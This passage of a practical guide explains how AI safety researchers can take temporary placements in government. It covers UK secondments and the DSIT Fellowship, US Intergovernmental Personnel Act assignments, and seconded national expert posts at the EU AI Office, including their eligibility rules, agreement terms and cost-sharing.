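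Nationality rules can be looser for secondees than for employees. The civil service guidance exempts people who are still employed by an outside organisation, but the Welsh Government applies the rules to them. DSIT's fellowship was open to people of any nationality who had a UK employer and the right to work in the UK. A foreign researcher who cannot take a policy job at AISI might therefore be able to do similar work on secondment. They should first check that their visa allows them to work at another organisation.

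The Welsh Government says a secondment takes at least four weeks to arrange, and it does not let anyone start until all the checks are complete and everyone has signed the agreement. People planning a secondment would be wise to allow several months, and to give their home employer a firm departure date only once the host has confirmed it.

### What the agreement must settle

The home employer, the department and the secondee all sign the agreement. Under civil service guidance, they are expected to use the home employer's standard document in most cases, but the Welsh Government insists on its own. The table shows the usual arrangement, based mainly on the civil service template.

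| Term | Usual arrangement | What to settle before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Home employer keeps paying it and decides any rise | Whether the person still gets bonuses and shares |
| Reimbursement | Host pays a fixed sum for basic salary and pension contributions, plus VAT where due | The maximum, and whether payments stop during a long absence |
| Tax | Home employer deducts income tax and national insurance | Who bears the employer's share of national insurance |
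| Pension | Person stays in the home employer's scheme | Whether the host covers the full employer contribution |
| Line management | Host directs the daily work; home employer handles appraisals, discipline and grievances | Who gives feedback to the home employer, and how often |
| Confidentiality | Neither organisation may ask for the other's confidential information; the Official Secrets Acts apply | What the person may tell colleagues at home |
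| Intellectual property | Secondee owns it and the host gets a permanent licence | Whether this fits the person's employment contract |
| Early termination | Either organisation can give notice, for example one month | Whether the secondee can give notice too |
| Right to return | Person remains an employee, with no guarantee of the same post | The post, grade and location on return |

The intellectual property clause makes the secondee personally responsible for the department's costs if the work infringes somebody else's rights. It may also conflict with the secondee's employment contract, since many employers own whatever their staff create. A researcher who will be writing evaluation software should ask for a lawyer to redraft the clause.

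Under the template, a company could recall an engineer at a month's notice to help finish a model. The template does not give the secondee the same right to end the secondment, but the Welsh Government lets any of the three parties give four weeks' notice.

A secondment ends immediately if the secondee stops being an employee of the home organisation, so someone whose charity runs out of money could lose both jobs on the same day. For people whose employer is secure, the greater risk is returning to find someone else doing their old job. The Welsh Government normally keeps posts open for at least 12 months when it seconds its staff elsewhere, and a secondee could reasonably ask their home employer to do the same.

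Secondees who hope to stay in government should check their agreement for a recruitment clause. The template forbids the department from trying to persuade the secondee to leave the home employer during the secondment and for an agreed period afterwards. The department can still hire a secondee who responds to a general recruitment campaign, so the safest way to stay is to apply for an advertised job.

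The template also lets the department disclose the secondee's name and employer, the work they did and how much the department paid. Secondees should assume that journalists and MPs may read this information.

### During the placement and afterwards

The secondee and the host manager agree on objectives at the start. The host manager directs the daily work, but the home employer usually carries out the annual appraisal and decides on any bonus. This can disadvantage someone who does sensitive work, because their manager at the home employer may know almost nothing about what they achieved. It helps to agree in advance that the host will send the home employer a short assessment that leaves out anything confidential.

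Regular contact with the home employer also matters, since a reorganisation there could change the job the secondee returns to. A monthly conversation is usually enough, as long as it doesn't cover confidential government business.

The Welsh Government prefers people to request an extension at least three months before the secondment ends. It does not allow a secondment to last more than four years in total, even with the Commission's approval.

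When the secondment ends, the host, the home employer and the secondee review what it achieved. Under the template, the secondee must return all documents connected with the work and delete any copies, so it is sensible to get permission in advance for anything they hope to publish. The government can restrict what some secondees do next, although those who return to their old jobs do not normally have to apply for permission.

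### The DSIT Fellowship

DSIT's fellowship makes the process easier by finding the hosts and setting standard terms. Its fourth cohort offered 12-month, part-time secondments starting in autumn 2026, and the DSIT brochure listed 33 possible placements. A year earlier, the department wanted to recruit 25 experts to work two or three days a week, according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT aims to bolster expertise with year long secondments*.

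The fellowship was for mid- to late-career experts. Applicants had to be employees who paid tax through PAYE, the system in which employers deduct it from wages. They also needed a direct affiliation with one of nine partner bodies, for example as a fellow or award-holder. These were:

- the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Royal Society of Edinburgh
- the Royal Academy of Engineering, the Institution of Engineering and Technology and the British Computer Society
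- the Academy of Medical Sciences and the Royal Economic Society
- techUK, a trade association for technology companies.

This requirement is a serious obstacle for younger researchers and staff at small AI safety charities, who may have no connection with any of these bodies. Someone whose company belongs to techUK should ask whether membership is enough. The list also changes. The guidance from DSIT (2025) named only seven partners, including the British Standards Institution, which was not on the 2026 list.

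By 6 May, candidates had to send a form and a statement of no more than 300 words on why they were suitable. They could apply for as many placements as they liked. Those who progressed had a "matching conversation" with the host, often with other members of the team. DSIT did not expect them to prepare anything, but it chose fellows partly on how the conversation went, so it would still have helped to bring an idea for the work. The department also considered candidates' experience, the likely effect on the host team, and the balance of the cohort.

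Eight of the placements were in AI. The most relevant to catastrophic risk was the Frontier AI Fellow, who would help the government's chief scientific adviser understand what advanced models can do and would also support AISI-led work on preparing for their dangers. Two placements were about copyright. The others covered AI's effects on jobs, AI in scientific research, public computing power, the classification of research data, and regulatory changes to promote innovation.

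The titles were only a starting point, because fellows helped design their own placements and could change direction later. Asiya Khan, from the University of Plymouth, joined a DSIT team that assessed AI risks and moved to AISI in a reorganisation. Khan worked on ways to measure the harm AI might cause and on a framework for recording risks from autonomous robots.

The scheme offered only part-time placements. People who already worked part-time for their home employer could apply, but people who planned to retire before their secondment ended could not.

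Burnham abolished DSIT between the application deadline and the planned start of the placements, so anyone hoping to apply in 2027 should first find out whether the fellowship is continuing and who runs it. The last two application deadlines were in May and June, so early spring would be a good time to ask.

### Other schemes

Two other civil service programmes have similar aims but suit different people. The Civil Service's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024) was for experienced digital and data staff, such as technical architects and lead developers. GovXchange is for people moving between the civil service and local government, so it is of little use to someone at an AI company or a charity.

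| | DSIT Fellowship | Digital Secondments | GovXchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it suits | Experts with ties to a partner body | Senior technologists | Civil servants and council staff |
| Length | 12 months, part-time | 6–12 months | Agreed for each placement |
| Selection | 300-word statement and matching conversation | CV, declaration of interests and possibly an interview | Informal matching meeting |
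| Reimbursement | Up to the equivalent civil service pay band | Host typically repays pay costs, plus VAT | Full, partial or none |

Digital secondees join at Grade 6 or deputy director level, the two grades below director. They may lead large projects, but like recruits to the US Tech Force, they mostly build and run government technology. The programme asked applicants whether they earned more than £97,000, probably because at the time the Commission had to approve secondments paid above a similar amount.

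GovXchange is the most flexible of the three. A manager can take part without a vacancy and design a placement around the skills of someone on the programme's database. If the first meeting goes badly, both sides stay on the database for another match.

Academics have further options. UKRI's *Sector transition* offered 50 policy fellowships in 2026, each lasting 18 months. UKRI pays 80 per cent of a fellowship's full cost. In the core scheme, the full cost can be up to £180,000, of which UKRI would pay £144,000 and the remaining £36,000 would have to come from elsewhere. The Foreign Office's AI research fellows work about two days a week for two years and remain employees of their universities.

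### Who bears the cost

DSIT's fellowship costs an employer nothing only if the employee earns no more than the department will reimburse, although DSIT told employers it was a "zero-cost professional development opportunity".

Suppose a charity lends a researcher who earns £120,000 a year to a department for two days a week. Those two days cost the charity £48,000 a year. Assume the department treats the work as equivalent to AISI's strategy lead job and will repay salary up to a full-time rate of £64,995, the top of that job's pay range. The department then repays two-fifths of £64,995, which is £25,998, and the charity pays the remaining £22,002.

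| Full-time salary | Cost of two days a week | Host repays | Home employer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | £24,000 | £24,000 | £0 |
| £120,000 | £48,000 | £25,998 | £22,002 |
| £300,000 | £120,000 | £25,998 | £94,002 |

These figures leave out on-costs, such as the employer's national insurance and pension contributions. If on-costs add 25 per cent to the researcher's salary, the two days cost £60,000. The charity would pay about £27,500 of this if the department added 25 per cent to the capped salary for on-costs, and about £34,000 if the department paid no on-costs. Civil Service Careers includes national insurance among the costs that hosts typically repay, but the template covers only salary and pension contributions, so the charity should get written confirmation of which on-costs the department will repay.

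The maximum also varies between schemes. A fellowship that placed AI developers in DSIT reimbursed salaries of up to £85,000 a year, according to C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025). At that rate, the charity would recover £34,000 for two days a week, leaving it £14,000 short.

For a charity with an income of £500,000, £22,002 is more than 4 per cent of the budget. The charity also loses two days a week of a senior person's time, and the £25,998 it gets back would pay for only about one day a week from somebody equally expensive. It could avoid the shortfall by lending a less senior employee, or ask a funder to cover it. It should also ask the department to pay monthly, since a small organisation may struggle to wait for a quarterly payment. A charity that has never charged VAT should check whether it must add it to these invoices.

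A frontier AI company can easily afford the shortfall, even for someone on £300,000, and may think it worth paying because the employee comes back knowing how the government makes decisions and whom to call. Capped reimbursement therefore makes it easier for departments to borrow people from the companies they may need to regulate than from the small charities that scrutinise those companies. A department that wants both kinds of expertise may have to reimburse charities in full.

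## Arranging a temporary assignment to a US federal agency

The closest American equivalent of a British secondment is an IPA assignment, named after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. It lets someone from a university, a state government or a qualifying nonprofit work in a federal agency for up to two years without giving up their job. The agency can pay the whole cost, so a small charity can lend a researcher without losing money. Companies can't lend staff under the Act, so an engineer at Google or Anthropic needs a different route into an agency.

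Congress wrote the Act mainly to strengthen state and local governments, partly by lending them federal experts. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes how federal agencies began using it within about five years to fill gaps in their own staff. Congress opened it to nonprofits in 1978 and to federally funded research centres in 1994. Federal employees can still go out on assignment, but they must then work for the government for as long as they were away, an obligation that does not apply to outsiders who come in.

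### Who qualifies

The detailed rules are in part 334 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006). Agencies can borrow people from:

- state, local and tribal governments, and associations that represent state and local governments or their officials
- accredited American colleges and universities
- federally funded research and development centres, such as those run by RAND and MITRE
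- nonprofits that an agency has certified as eligible.

To be certified, a nonprofit must have as one of its principal functions providing advice, research, education or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. A think tank that briefs officials on AI should find this easy to show, but a charity that only publishes mathematical work on alignment may have to explain how governments use it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, as likely to be eligible.

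The Act excludes all for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, which have a legal duty to consider the public good as well as profit. OpenAI's position is less clear because it has both nonprofit and for-profit parts, and eligibility would depend on which one employs the person. An engineer on the company's payroll is probably ineligible. Independent researchers do not qualify either, because they have no employer to lend them.

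The person must have worked for the home employer for at least 90 days in a career position. This rules out students with temporary jobs as research or teaching assistants. A postdoctoral researcher on a short contract should ask the agency whether the post counts.

An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more if everyone agrees. After four continuous years, the person must go back to the home employer for at least 12 months before taking another assignment. Assignments separated by a break of 60 days or less count as continuous.

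### Detail or appointment

An IPA assignment is legally either a detail or an appointment. A person on a detail works at the agency but remains an employee of the home employer for most purposes. A person on an appointment also becomes a temporary federal employee, without having to compete for the position. The table draws on the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* and on OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the current official guidance.

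| | Detail | Appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Employee status | Employee of the home employer; federal ethics laws apply | Federal employee for most purposes, who keeps a job to return to |
| Pay | Home salary, sometimes with a federal top-up | Federal salary, normally from the bottom of the grade |
| Health insurance | Home employer's plan | Home employer's plan, or a federal one if the appointment ends that cover |
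| Pension | No federal pension | Normally no federal pension |
| Leave | Home employer's rules | Federal rules |
| Rewards | Letters of commendation | Federal awards, and pay rises within the grade if the appointment is for more than a year |
| Managing federal staff | Can lead projects but not appraise or discipline staff | The same |

A detail usually suits someone who earns more than the government would pay. A professor on $250,000, for example, can keep that salary. An appointment may suit a home employer that does not want to run the payroll and wait for repayment. If the home employer stops its pension or health contributions during an appointment, the law lets the agency pay them instead.

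Someone on a low salary may want to ask how the agency will classify the work, because this can affect their pay. Suppose a researcher earns $90,000 at a charity and the agency details them to an established federal post with a minimum salary of $120,000. The agency has to make up the $30,000 difference. If it gives the researcher a set of tasks for one project, outside any established post, the salary can stay at $90,000 under OPM's guidance.

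Agencies' guides do not always match OPM's rules on supervision. The US Geological Survey's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program Guidance* allows people on assignment to supervise federal employees. An older OPM page, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, also allowed this. OPM's current guidance lets people on assignment assign work and set deadlines, but not carry out performance reviews or take disciplinary action. Anyone invited to run a team should find out who will handle reviews and discipline.

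The choice between an appointment and a detail matters most to people who aren't US citizens. According to USGS, citizenship requirements apply to appointments but not to details. A foreign researcher at an American university might therefore be able to join, on detail, an agency that could not hire them. They would still need a visa that allows the work and a project that doesn't require a security clearance.

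### From first contact to first day

Agency managers initiate IPA assignments, and there is no central application, so the first step is to find a manager who has too few people to solve a problem. As in Britain, it helps to propose a specific project, such as a year designing tests of whether a model can find software flaws.

NIST's AI centre is the obvious place to ask about technical work on AI safety. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published in December 2025, invited engineers, AI researchers, and cyber and biology experts to fill in a short form. It offered federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, but did not mention the Act, so applicants should raise it themselves. The centre has since changed its name, and recent NIST publications call it CAISSI.

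The home employer also has to agree. One expert told the Institute for Law & AI that academics can struggle to get leave for an assignment even with plenty of notice. It helps to bring the employer a proposed start date, a plan for covering the person's teaching or research, and a rough budget.

If the home employer is a nonprofit new to the scheme, the agency must then certify it. The nonprofit sends its articles of incorporation, bylaws, IRS letter of nonprofit status, and evidence of its work for governments or universities. Certification is permanent, and other agencies can accept it, though they may ask to see the documents again. A nonprofit can't get certified in advance, because an agency only considers it once there is a particular person to borrow, but it can have the documents ready. If the agency refuses certification, the nonprofit can ask OPM to reconsider.

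Next, the agency and the home employer negotiate the costs and draft a written agreement covering duties, goals, length, pay, leave and supervision. It should also guarantee that the person can return to their old job or to one with comparable pay, duties and seniority. British secondees often have to negotiate this for themselves, so an American assignee should check that the agreement includes this guarantee.

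At the US Geological Survey, the ethics and human resources offices can review the draft agreement at the same time. The assignee should file a financial disclosure report before the agreement is final, so the ethics office can check for conflicts of interest. Someone who owns shares in an AI company should mention this at the first meeting with the agency, because the agency may have to redesign the job if the ethics office discovers the shares in the last week.

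The assignee, the home employer and an authorised agency official all sign the agreement before work begins. OPM does not have to approve it, but the process typically takes three to six months and can take a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A security clearance can add more time. An agency that has borrowed staff from the same organisation before should be faster, since its lawyers have already agreed most of the wording.

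Either organisation can end the assignment at any time, but should give 30 days' written notice with reasons if possible. As with a British secondment, the assignment also ends automatically if the person stops working for the home employer.

The General Services Administration (GSA) set out its policy on the Act in an order that expires on 12 December 2026 (GSA, 2019). The Act will still apply after that date, but the agency's internal procedure may change, so anyone arranging an assignment there this month will need to check for updates.

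### Who pays

The agency can pay all, some or none of the cost of an assignment. OPM advises that the organisation that benefits more should pay more, but allows exceptions when either side cannot afford its share. There is no equivalent of the salary cap that leaves some British charities out of pocket.

Suppose a nonprofit pays a researcher $150,000 a year, and benefits such as health insurance and pension contributions add 30 per cent, or $45,000. The full cost is $195,000. If the agency agrees to pay 70 per cent of that, it pays $136,500 and the nonprofit pays $58,500.

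| Agreement | Yearly cost | Agency pays | Home employer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency pays everything | $195,000 | $195,000 | $0 |
| Agency pays 70% of salary and benefits | $195,000 | $136,500 | $58,500 |
| Agency pays 70% of salary only | $195,000 | $105,000 | $90,000 |
| Agency pays 70%, one day a week | $39,000 | $27,300 | $11,700 |
| Agency pays nothing | $195,000 | $0 | $195,000 |

The second and third rows show why "70 per cent" is too vague for an agreement: leaving out benefits would cost the home employer another $31,500 a year. The U.S. Code allows agencies to repay employers' benefit contributions, and OPM's current guidance includes benefits among the costs that organisations can share. However, the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Toolkit* (2020), a draft guide by a federal team that tests government programmes, lists these contributions among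 the costs an agency might not be allowed to repay. It also lists office space and staff support, so a university should not count on recovering its usual overheads.

Part-time assignments cost less and can be easier for a home employer to accept. The Office of Evaluation Sciences has borrowed people for 5 to 100 per cent of their time. Jake Bowers, a political scientist and statistician at the University of Illinois, spent 30 per cent of his time working for it remotely from 2015 to 2019. A similar arrangement could suit an evaluation researcher who needs to keep a lab going.

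The agency can also pay for travel and either a daily living allowance or some moving costs, but not both. OPM tells agencies not to pay the allowance for an assignment expected to last more than a year. The agency cannot pay the costs of buying or selling a home. Someone who accepts this money has to stay for a year or the whole assignment, whichever is shorter, and may have to repay it if they leave early.

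A charitable foundation can cover the home employer's share. It normally pays the home employer rather than the agency, because most agencies have no legal power to accept such gifts. This helps organisations that couldn't otherwise afford to lend anyone, but it can cause political trouble. Cui and colleagues write that Senator Chuck Grassley began a review of agencies' use of the Act after Politico reported in 2022 that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. A home employer that uses donated money should tell the agency who the donor is before anyone signs the agreement.

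### Where AI specialists have used the Act

The best-documented AI case is Ben Buchanan's IPA assignment to the Biden White House. Buchanan was directing a project on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) when Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, brought him into the White House. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan later played an important part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

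The same case illustrates critics' objections to the Act. CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that AI experts on such assignments might be shaping policy to suit their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

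The Washington Examiner acknowledges that these ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views. The government also repaid Buchanan's salary, unlike in a placement funded by a donor. Still, someone from an organisation with one dominant funder should expect questions about that funder, even when the agency covers the full cost.

Lynne Parker, who directed the National AI Initiative Office, was on an Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment at the White House science office. The science office had four people on IPA assignments in 2020, under President Trump, and approved 32 assignments between January 2021 and August 2022, under President Biden, so its use of the Act may depend on who is in charge.

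Science agencies rely on it more steadily. Cui and colleagues found that people on IPA assignments made up 12.3 per cent of the National Science Foundation's full-time equivalent staff in 2022. At DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, the share was about half. Most of these people did not work on AI, but both agencies fund a lot of AI research, and a researcher on assignment may help decide which projects get money. The figures predate the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, so they are a better guide to which agencies know how to use the Act than to how many places are open now.

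NIST has also borrowed academics for AI work, though not necessarily under the Act. According to NIST's *Robert Reich*, the political philosopher Rob Reich became a senior adviser to its AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the present centre, while on public service leave from Stanford. His job was to bring in the views of civil society groups. A university programme for scholars in public service helped make the leave possible, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*. A professor could ask whether their own university has such a programme, which could cover what the agency won't.

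### Can an assignment lead to a permanent job?

OPM tells agencies not to offer a permanent job to anyone on an IPA assignment, although many people hope that a good year at an agency will lead to one. It states in its guidance that the programme is "not to be used as a mechanism to facilitate career changes". OPM was using that wording by 2008, and it was still in the guidance in July 2026.

OPM's position is awkward because it also encourages agencies to use the Act for hard-to-fill jobs, such as information technology roles. An agency that follows both pieces of advice will train a scarce specialist and then have to let them go. The National Science Foundation sees some benefit in this turnover because it wants a constant supply of people with new ideas, but a small AI testing team may find it much harder to lose the person who built its tests.

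The restriction comes from OPM's guidance, and part 334 of the regulations contains nothing similar. The safest reading is that an agency should not promise someone a job in advance or simply convert the assignment into one. Nothing in part 334 stops a person on assignment from competing for an advertised job like any other applicant.

Anyone considering leaving their home employer for another job should be honest with that employer. The assignment agreement has to explain how the person will use their new skills when the assignment ends, and the employer may be paying $58,500 a year partly to benefit from those skills. The person should also wait to resign until they have a final offer and a start date, because resigning ends the assignment immediately.

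People who mainly want a federal career are usually better off applying for a federal job from the start. An IPA assignment makes more sense for people who would be content to return to their employer afterward.

### What company employees can do instead

The Institute for Law & AI has recommended that Congress let agencies borrow AI security experts from companies under the Act, with safeguards against undue influence. As of June 2026, the regulations still excluded companies, but their employees have several alternatives.

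| Route | Who pays | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Resign and take a federal job | Agency | No job to return to, and usually a large pay cut |
| Take unpaid leave for a temporary federal job | Agency | The company must agree to hold the job open |
| Become a government expert or consultant | Agency, or the company if the person waives federal pay | Cannot do the work of regular staff |
| Join an exchange programme | Usually the agency | Depends on a suitable programme being open |

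Resigning gives the person the widest choice of government work and makes it clear who employs them, but any shares they keep can still create a conflict of interest.

Unpaid leave is closer to a secondment. The agency hires the person for a fixed period, often under a special authority that avoids a full competition, and their employer promises to take them back. The employer normally has to stop their salary, because federal law restricts outside pay for government work. Employees should get the promise of a job in writing, along with what will happen to their unvested shares and health insurance.

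Experts and consultants can come from any company. They can legally keep their company salary if they give up their federal pay, in which case the agency pays almost nothing. But they may not cover staff shortages, manage federal employees or make final policy decisions. Someone who works more than half-time can stay for two years at most. This route could suit an engineer who helps an agency investigate one serious incident, but not one who wants to spend a year writing rules. Officials may also hesitate to show sensitive information about one AI company to someone paid by another.

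Agencies can also set up exchange programmes with industry, with appointments lasting up to four years. The US Tech Force partners with technology companies, although most of its work is building software. Before applying to a programme, a company employee should ask whether the host team works on AI policy or testing and whether their employer has to nominate them.

People who already want to leave industry can also join an eligible university or nonprofit and go on assignment from there. Someone who started a career post at METR on 1 January 2027 would complete the required 90 days at the end of March. The agency could prepare the paperwork in the meantime, so the assignment might begin by the summer. But the post at METR would have to be a real job, because OPM does not allow assignments that mainly serve the employee's own interests.

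## Secondments to the European Commission and to other governments

The European Commission also takes staff on secondment, but mainly from national governments. Its rules exclude staff from almost all companies and allow staff from nonprofits only by special permission. A safety researcher who wants to work at the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, will therefore usually have to apply for a job there.

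### Who can become a seconded national expert

A seconded national expert works at the Commission for a fixed period while their home employer keeps paying their salary. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008) sets the rules. The employer must normally be an intergovernmental organisation or a national, regional or local administration, which includes parliaments, courts and central banks.

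The expert must have worked for that employer for at least 12 months and have at least three years' relevant experience. They need a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. They must also be a national of an EU country, of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland, or of a candidate country that has a staffing agreement with the Commission. The Commission can waive the nationality rule, but it can also set narrower eligibility rules for a particular vacancy.

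The first secondment lasts between six months and two years. The Commission can renew it up to a total of four years, or six in exceptional cases. Someone who has served four years or more must wait six years before another secondment.

### Pay and allowances

The employer must keep paying the expert the same salary and covering their pension and social security. The Decision does not provide for the Commission to reimburse these costs, but the Commission normally pays the expert an allowance for living away from home. *Adjustment of subsistence allowances for SNEs*, a notice from the EU agency Cedefop, gives the rate as €180.65 a day from January 2026, plus up to €1,019.33 a month depending on how far the expert has moved.

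The daily allowance covers weekends and holidays. An expert from Vienna, more than 800 km from Brussels, would also receive €541.91 a month for distance, bringing their total allowances to about €72,400 a year, which could be more than their salary.

This money comes with the same conditions as officials' expatriation allowance, so someone who already lives in Brussels may not qualify. The Commission also advertises some "cost-free" secondments, for which it pays neither the allowances nor moving costs. Four of the 32 vacancies were cost-free in a July 2026 list that Lithuania's Permanent Representation to the EU passed on (*Dėl naujų darbo skelbimų persiuntimo*, 2026).

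### What an expert may do

Seconded experts assist the Commission's own staff and may not act as middle or senior managers, even while their boss is away. They normally attend outside meetings as observers or as part of a delegation led by a Commission official. A director-general can send an expert alone with written instructions, but the expert can never negotiate for the Commission or commit it to anything. The Commission must approve the expert's work and sign any official document that results from it.

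Seconded experts can still do substantial work. In 2024 the AI Office advertised a one-year secondment for a policy specialist who might investigate suspected breaches of the AI Act, request documents from companies and help evaluate models (European Commission, *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert*, 2024). An expert could do much of the analysis behind a fine but would have no say in whether to impose it.

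The publication rule matters to researchers because an expert who wants to publish anything about the EU's work has to tell their head of unit, who has 30 working days to object. The EU also owns whatever the expert produces in the job, whereas the British civil service template lets secondees keep their intellectual property.

An expert who wants to leave early must give three months' notice and get both the Commission and the employer to agree. Either the Commission or the employer can end the secondment with the same notice, without anyone else's agreement.

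### Companies and nonprofits

To protect the Commission's independence from private interests, the Decision restricts who can lend it staff. The Commission's head of personnel can make an exception for a university or independent research organisation that does not distribute profits, if the Commission temporarily needs specific expertise. A nonprofit that evaluates AI models could make a reasonable case for an exception, but one that mainly campaigns for regulation would struggle to show that it is a research organisation.

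The Decision lets the commissioner responsible for personnel waive even these conditions, but only in exceptional cases. A company could therefore lend an engineer in theory, though it would be unwise to plan on this.

The application process is another obstacle. The Commission accepts applications only through a country's Permanent Representation (its embassy to the EU) or another channel the Commission has agreed to, and disregards any sent directly by candidates or their employers. Lithuania's Permanent Representation forwarded the July vacancies to 13 ministries and a government agency, but to no universities or charities. A researcher outside government may have to ask for the list of vacancies to find out about them.

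A national AI institute can lend staff to the Commission if it is part of an EU member state's government. Britain's AISI cannot use a vacancy open only to member states, but people do move between AISI and the EU AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that Friederike Grosse-Holz had joined the AI Office from AISI, and that at least two people had gone the other way that year. These seem to have been ordinary job changes rather than secondments.

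### How the AI Office has recruited

The AI Office has relied mostly on fixed-term contracts. Temporary agents fill vacant posts for a set time or do highly specialised work. Contract agents add capacity where the Commission has too few permanent officials, usually for no more than six years. In two rounds in 2024, the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the office. Other early recruits included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and Simon Möller, who came from Google.

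Growth has been slower than planned.

| When | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 planned for the launch that June | Law Society of Ireland |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 71 in the safety and compliance units combined | Politis |

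The plan reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) therefore took well over a year to fulfil. The 2025 target would have brought the office to about 160 people. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, gave the later figure of 140 in a parliamentary reply, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Counts of the safety team also differ. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in late July. Virkkunen may have counted differently, or some people may have left.

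Transformer blamed the delays on low pay, slow procedures and nationality. The AI Office's recent job adverts had offered $55,000 to $120,000, and the top of that range was close to the bottom of AISI's range for research scientists. EU staff pay relatively little tax, which narrows the gap. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities.

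Senior posts took even longer to fill. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If this is the same job, filling it took up to a year and a half. The office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who are not on its staff.

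The largest recent opportunity was a call for about 40 contract agents to help enforce the AI Act during 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised roles for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The technical areas it listed were unusually relevant to catastrophic risk and included model evaluation, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment, cyber threats and loss of control.

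Paralegals would join Function Group III, a pay and grading category for assistants, and the others would join Function Group IV, which is for more specialised work. Contracts last one year at first and can continue for up to six. The posts depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission can postpone or cancel them.

The call closed on 8 September, but the office will search the applications whenever a post opens. People who missed it can still register in CAST, the EU's permanent database for contract staff, and watch for individual vacancies. They only need to register to apply, but they must pass a multiple-choice test before they can start.

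The office has also tried to fix its hiring process. In July it advertised for an administrative assistant whose main tasks might include organising recruitment for the enforcement teams, according to the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026).

Another 40 people would bring the two units to about 111 if nobody left, but even that may be too few. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 for at least 200. Eight think tanks asked for an enforcement team of 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). For an applicant, the shortage could mean more responsibility early on, but also less time to investigate each model.

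Seconded experts seem to be a small part of the recent recruitment. The Commission first advertised one AI Office post with a start date in early 2026, then advertised it again in December 2025 for a start in the second quarter, which suggests that it had not found anyone. The job in the European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2025) mostly involved encouraging businesses and public bodies to use AI. Neither a European Commission (2026) list of 26 vacancies from May nor July's list included any in the AI Office.

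National officials can also come to the Commission for professional training, a traineeship of three to five months. It usually starts in March or October. Their employer pays for it, and the Commission pays no allowance. A traineeship is long enough to learn how the office works, but probably too short to follow an investigation to its end.

### A ministry official and a nonprofit researcher

An Austrian ministry official who works on AI would be eligible for a secondment to the AI Office. A German researcher at an AI safety nonprofit in Berlin could also try for a secondment, or apply for a contract there.

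| | Official on secondment | Researcher on secondment | Researcher on a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main condition | A suitable vacancy | A suitable vacancy and special permission | EU citizenship, relevant skills and a test |
| Where to apply | Austria's Permanent Representation | Germany's Permanent Representation | Directly to the Commission |
| Who pays the salary | Ministry | Nonprofit | Commission |
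| Usual limit | Four years | Four years | Six years |
| Afterwards | Still employed by the ministry | Still employed by the nonprofit | Needs another job |

The official should first ask the ministry's EU or personnel team to pass on any AI Office vacancies, and find out whether the ministry would agree to a secondment. The ministry has to manage without the official while paying the full salary, so it helps to explain what the ministry would gain. Austria, for example, has its own duties under the AI Act, and someone who had worked on investigations in Brussels could help carry out those duties.

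When a suitable vacancy appears, the official sends a CV through the ministry and the Permanent Representation. The December 2025 notice allowed about ten weeks for applications, with an expected start between April and June, so the wait from advert to arrival is likely to be about four to six months. Finding a suitable vacancy is the hard part because those about AI safety are rare. An official who has seen none after a year might apply for a contract instead.

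The researcher's nonprofit would need to persuade the Commission that it was an independent research organisation and that nobody in a public administration could easily supply the same expertise. Germany's Permanent Representation would have to support this with evidence and forward the application.

The nonprofit would also have to pay €175,000 for a two-year secondment if the researcher earns €70,000 a year and pension and other employment costs add 25 per cent. A US agency could repay all of that, and a British department at least part of it. A grant might also cover the cost.

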